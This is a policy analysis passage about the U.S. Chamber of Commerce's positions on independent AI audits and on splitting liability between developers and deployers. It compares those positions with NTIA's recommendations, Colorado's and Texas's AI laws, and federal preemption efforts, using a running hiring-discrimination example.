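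These positions conflict less with the Chamber's than they appear to, because the Chamber was writing about every business that builds or uses AI, and Anthropic about highly capable general-purpose models, which few companies can afford to build. An audit costing hundreds of thousands of dollars would be a minor expense for those companies. Licensing could still protect them from smaller rivals, as several of NTIA's commenters feared. Anthropic and the Chamber agreed that there is a shortage of qualified examiners, which affects both kinds of audit.

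### Evidence since 2023

New York City has provided the most direct test. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no passing score, so an employer could publish the 70 percent ratio from the earlier hiring example and keep using the software.

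*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 that had posted audit reports and 13 that had posted the required notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

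This is evidence against the idea that a requirement on paper will create a strong market for audits. Voluntary audits would not necessarily work better, since an employer that ignores a legal duty is unlikely to volunteer. More likely, a law needs a clear scope and an agency that checks compliance. Neither review set out to measure whether audit costs had driven small vendors from the market, so the Chamber's prediction remains largely untested there.

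Evidence on costs is also thin. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that verification under its proposed AI Act would cost a supplier €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system priced at about €170,000. That is far below the Chamber's figure, but it was a forecast. The Act is much stricter than anything the Chamber wanted, yet it lets developers of most high-risk systems, including hiring software, check their own compliance. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the price of an independent audit.

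ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, was still a draft when NTIA reported in March 2024. It came out in July 2025 and partly addresses TechNet's complaint about auditors' credentials. But these bodies examine a company's procedures for managing AI, so a certificate could show that an employer regularly reviews its hiring software without showing that the software treats women fairly.

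Lawmakers have required few outside audits. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, whose owners can easily afford them. In California, the governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required annual third-party audits of developers of the most expensive models. A law he signed a year later requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess their models, which is closer to PwC's suggestion than to an audit requirement.

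Some developers have since voluntarily given outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

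The Chamber can cite these arrangements as proof that serious outside scrutiny does not need a mandate. But relying on goodwill has limits, because each company chose its examiners and agreed on the terms, which a bank cannot do with its regulator. METR was involved at both companies, which suggests that qualified evaluators are still scarce.

### The change of administration and the Chamber's later letters

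NTIA had presented its recommendations as a continuation of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The AI Action Plan that followed in July called for guidelines and testing facilities to help agencies evaluate AI, which overlaps with the support NTIA had wanted, but it did not include the proposal to require independent evaluation of high-risk systems in general. Agencies may still have powers to require evaluations in their own fields, but the recommendation no longer had White House support.

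The Chamber became more specific about testing in February 2024, when it asked NIST for voluntary, industry-specific guidance on red-teaming, including how far a deployer can rely on tests its vendor has run. Relying on a vendor's tests is a practical problem for an employer that buys hiring software and cannot inspect the model. An independent audit would be one solution, but the Chamber did not mention audits.

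In the Chamber's September letter on NIST's proposed testing standard, Richards (2025) asked NIST to make adversarial testing a core part of the standard instead of an optional appendix, as the outline had it, because ordinary checks may miss some vulnerabilities. He also asked for continuous monitoring after deployment, a common scale for the severity of problems, and checks on where a model came from. A company that did all this would examine its systems much more thoroughly than one that followed the Chamber's 2023 advice.

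But Richards wanted the standard to remain voluntary and did not say that the testers should come from outside the company. He neither repeated nor withdrew the Chamber's concerns about mandatory audits. The Chamber had raised its expectations of how companies should test their systems, but its position on mandatory outside audits had not changed.

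## Who should answer when an AI system causes harm

If an audit shows that hiring software treats women unfairly, someone must still decide whether the developer or the employer should answer for the harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed this question in its April 2022 letter to NIST and, in more detail, in its 2023 letter to NTIA. It wanted responsibility to rest with whoever could deal with a problem, and the law to protect companies that look for problems and act on them.

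### Developers, deployers and users

In 2022 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked NIST to state throughout the AI RMF that developers, deployers and users share responsibility for managing AI risk. It also wanted any user who adapts a general-purpose tool, such as a language model, for a high-risk use to have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The AI RMF sets no such requirements, so the Chamber presumably meant those in laws or contracts. The rule makes sense where only the user knows what the tool will be used for. For example, a company that sells a language model to 10,000 customers cannot easily tell which of them use it to screen job applicants.

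In 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that developers should not be able to "completely shift the burden" of accountability to a deployer that uses a system as intended and instructed. It said developers should be required to give deployers detailed instructions for preparing their data, testing for bias, reducing foreseeable risks, training staff, keeping enough human oversight and following the rules.

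This refined the 2022 position, which concerned a user who puts a general tool to a new and riskier use, whereas the later statement concerns a deployer who keeps to the developer's purpose. But the Chamber had shifted some responsibility to developers, and the word "completely" leaves open how much of it they could still pass on. Neither letter settles the case in between, where a developer sells a model for any lawful purpose and says nothing about hiring.

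The instructions are also one of the few duties on business that the Chamber was willing to accept in the letter. It did not say whether a statute, a regulator or a contract should impose them.

NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a chapter of its accountability report, divides responsibility in a similar way. Developers make the early decisions and know the most about the model, while deployers know the setting and may alter the system, so NTIA wanted both to be accountable. It also wanted deployers to tell developers about their changes and the system's actual effects. The Chamber had asked only for information from developers. Without reports from employers that use its system, a developer might never learn that its instructions do not work.

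### The Chamber's legal proposals

The Chamber wanted government to rely on existing law where possible. It cited a joint statement in which four federal agencies said their powers already covered automated systems, and it wanted those agencies to stay within the authority Congress had given them. It also sought to protect the role of sector regulators. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, for example, states define unfair discrimination in insurance, and a general law on AI bias could give insurers a second definition to satisfy. Relying on existing law also benefits the public, because a job applicant then has the same rights whether a person or a program rejected her.

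The Chamber asked NTIA to convene interested parties to write voluntary model contract clauses for dividing responsibility between companies. These could help a small employer without its own lawyer. But a contract mainly settles which company pays, and a job applicant is not a party to it. A large developer may also be able to dictate the terms. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which NTIA quoted, proposed a law to stop software makers with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract.

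The Chamber's most important proposal on liability was an affirmative defense, which lets a defendant escape or reduce liability by proving some further fact. If federal or state governments considered laws on algorithmic bias, the Chamber wanted those laws to protect a defendant that had tested itself and taken steps to fix what it found. Such protection makes sense because a company that tests its hiring software and finds a disparity has produced evidence that a rejected applicant could use against it, so its lawyers may prefer that it never test.

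The defense would be hard to use without records, but keeping them is in tension with the Chamber's warning about data-protection claims and conflicts with duties to delete data. Suppose an employer keeps every résumé and score for three years. It can then check its software for bias and prove that it did so, but a hacker could steal the files, and an applicant might have a legal right to have hers erased. Lawmakers can resolve the conflict by stating which duty prevails. An employer could also keep summary results that identify nobody, although it would need the individual files to repeat the test.

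Finally, the Chamber wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law before any AI law, but supported a privacy law only if it displaced state privacy laws. It reasoned that AI systems depend on data, so a privacy law would settle many questions about AI. That reasoning is fair for training data, but less so for whether a developer must supply instructions. The proposed order would also have let a stalled privacy bill delay AI legislation indefinitely. When Colorado passed its first broad AI law in 2024, the country still had no national privacy law.

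### A hiring system under the Chamber's proposals

Suppose an employer builds a hiring screen on a general-purpose language model. In the first six months, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the screen passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women. It would have passed 90 more women if it had passed them at the men's rate, and some of the women it rejected were qualified. A court would find the screen unlawful.

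Under the Chamber's 2022 position, the employer must meet any requirements for high-risk systems because the employer turned a general tool into a hiring system. Under the 2023 position, the developer must give the employer detailed instructions. If the developer marketed the model for hiring and the employer followed the instructions, the developer must also bear part of the burden, though the Chamber did not say how much. If the developer told customers not to use the model for hiring, the burden falls on the employer.

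Suppose the employer tests the screen after six months, finds the disparity and changes the software, so that women pass at 27 percent. The affirmative defense could protect it from claims by women it rejected before the change, because the Chamber did not make the defense conditional on reconsidering them. An employer that had never tested would not have this protection. The developer might also raise the defense if it had tested its model and acted on the results. Both companies might then avoid liability under the new law, even though the screen had unlawfully rejected qualified women.

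The women might still win under older laws. Federal employment law lets applicants challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if the exclusion was unintentional. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business, but having tested the software is not a sufficient defense by itself. The Chamber proposed its defense for new laws on algorithmic bias, so that defense would change the outcome much less if applicants could still bring claims under the older laws.

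### NTIA's chapter on liability

NTIA agreed with the Chamber that existing law applies to AI. It noted in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that the Federal Trade Commission had acted against companies for allegedly deceptive claims about their algorithms, and had sometimes secured the destruction of algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data. But commenters wanted more clarity on how the law would apply. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, pointed out that civil rights and consumer protection laws have not traditionally covered some of the companies that build and use AI. The developer in the hiring example, for instance, could argue that it is not the applicants' employer.

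Proof is a more basic difficulty. According to CDT, a plaintiff may not know that a company used AI at all, let alone how the system worked or how it treated similar people. The company has most of this information, and the Chamber expected much of it to stay with the company. NTIA thought that better documentation and disclosure would help people decide whether to sue and help careful companies defend themselves.

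NTIA was noncommittal about safe harbors, which are rules that shield people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Few commenters discussed them. Senator Dick Durbin warned against exempting those who develop, deploy or use AI from liability for harm, and Global Partners Digital, a human rights organization, thought liability waivers inappropriate. These objections are strongest against a general exemption. The Chamber's proposal was narrower, since a company would have to test and act, but it did not specify how good the test had to be or how much the company had to fix. There was more support for protecting researchers and some auditors. NTIA wanted the people AI affects, as well as the companies that would benefit, to be involved in examining any safe harbor.

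NTIA considered the design of AI liability largely beyond the scope of its report. Besides guidance on existing liability rules, Goodman recommended only that agencies consider how to supplement those rules if needed. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, was more definite, telling reporters he wanted government to impose liability on technology companies that break their own terms of service, according to Communications Daily's *NTIA’s Davidson Seeks Federal Audits of ‘High-Risk’ AI Systems* (2024).

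### State laws and credit for following the AI RMF

States took up the idea of protecting companies that find their own violations, and two of them tied that protection to NIST's work.

| Law or proposal | What the company must do | Role of NIST's guidance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber's proposal, 2023 | Test itself and take active steps to fix problems | None specified | Proposal |
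| Colorado's 2024 act | Find and cure the violation | Company must otherwise follow the AI RMF or a comparable framework | Replaced before it took effect |
| Texas's 2025 act | Find the violation in one of several ways | Matters only if the company finds it by internal review | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2026 act | No such defense, but usually 60 days to cure | None | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

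The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* protects a defendant from liability if it discovers a violation through testing, through feedback or by following state guidelines. A defendant can also rely on an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists compliance with the NIST profile among the act's safe harbors, but from the act's wording, compliance appears to count only together with an internal review. A company that discovers a violation through testing does not need to follow NIST guidance.

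The Texas defense is in one respect more generous than the Chamber's, since it does not expressly require the company to fix what it finds. It also matters less, because the act's ban on discrimination covers only AI developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparity in results is not enough by itself to prove intent, so the figures of 210 women and 300 men in the hiring example would not establish a violation. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and a company first gets 60 days to cure the problem. The applicants could still use other laws.

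Colorado, by contrast, gives companies no automatic credit for following the AI RMF. Its 2024 act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June and then replaced it in May. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST and provides that complying with the act is no defense to violating other laws. A company that follows the AI RMF may still find it easier to show that it took care.

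Much of the new act nevertheless resembles the Chamber's division of responsibility:

- Developers must describe the system's intended uses and known limitations, and give instructions for use, monitoring and human review.
- A company that deliberately changes a general tool into a covered decision system can take on a developer's duties. One that builds a system only for internal use is exempt from these, but still has a deployer's duties.
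- In discrimination cases, courts divide fault between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed, contracted for or otherwise provided for.

The act departs from the Chamber's advice on contracts and records. It voids clauses that make one company pay for the other's violations of state discrimination law, with an exception for developers whose customers misuse the system. Developers and their customers must both keep records for at least three years. An employer must also tell applicants that it uses such a system and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the software's role. The applicant can then ask for the names of the software and its developer. These disclosures address CDT's complaint that people may not know AI was involved, but they do not tell an applicant how the software treated others.

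In October 2026, the Chamber was still trying to soften the rules for carrying out the act. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on its behalf for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules come out. The draft would make employers name each source of personal data and would presume they know their vendors' sources. Crenshaw wanted employers to disclose only categories of sources, or at least not to answer for sources further up the chain. An employer may well be unable to trace all of a data broker's suppliers, but an applicant told only that the data came from "public records" would struggle to find out who made an error.

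The timing of the act's enforcement is less certain. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI challenged the earlier act in April. But in late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January 2027 as the compliance date.

### Federal preemption and the October 2025 letter

While Texas was finishing its act, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The governor's office said he was signing the bill because it was unclear what federal law would provide. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from its budget bill.

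The Chamber was still pressing for preemption in October 2025, when Richards (2025) urged the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to adopt a federal strategy that would preempt state AI laws, except in fields such as insurance that states have always regulated. The office had asked which regulations were holding back AI. Richards argued that small businesses could not afford to follow many different laws, and noted that states had introduced more than 1,100 bills that year. Differing state laws are a serious concern for an employer that recruits across the country, but most bills never become law. Richards also cited a forecast that Colorado's 2024 act would eliminate up to 40,000 jobs, which nobody can now check because the act never took effect.

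Richards wanted a single federal standard that was lenient on discrimination. He argued that claims involving AI should generally require proof of intent and proof that the model had used information about a protected characteristic, because statistical disparities can have harmless causes. But the Supreme Court has recognized employment claims without proof of intent since 1971, and employers can already defend a disparity by showing that the practice is necessary. Richards was therefore asking to narrow the kind of existing law that the Chamber had told NTIA to rely on.

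The change would also undercut the Chamber's own affirmative defense. A language model can favor men based on clues in their résumés, even if no one tells it an applicant's sex. Under the intent standard, the employer would probably win whether or not it had tested the model. Testing might even hurt the employer, because it would then be harder to deny knowing about the disparity. Durbin had warned NTIA about this kind of gap, in which a company escapes a law that requires intent because it left the decision to software.

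Richards also worried that guidance can acquire legal weight. He complained that states increasingly cited the AI RMF as a "de facto regulatory baseline", and asked for a revision in line with the White House's AI Action Plan. He said that SR 11-7, the banking guidance that the Chamber had recommended to NIST as an example in 2021, now also acted as de facto regulation and required too much paperwork for low-risk models. His concern is reasonable where a state makes voluntary guidance compulsory. But Texas uses NIST's profile to protect companies, and any defense for companies that test themselves needs some standard for adequate testing.

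Richards proposed an "explainability safe harbor" for lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, which is difficult with models whose results are hard to interpret. The safe harbor would let lenders use such models under their own internal controls while still meeting the act's transparency requirements. Richards did not explain how a lender could give an applicant specific reasons if it could not get them from the model.

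In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and a year later companies were preparing for Colorado's act and new California rules on automated decisions, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027.
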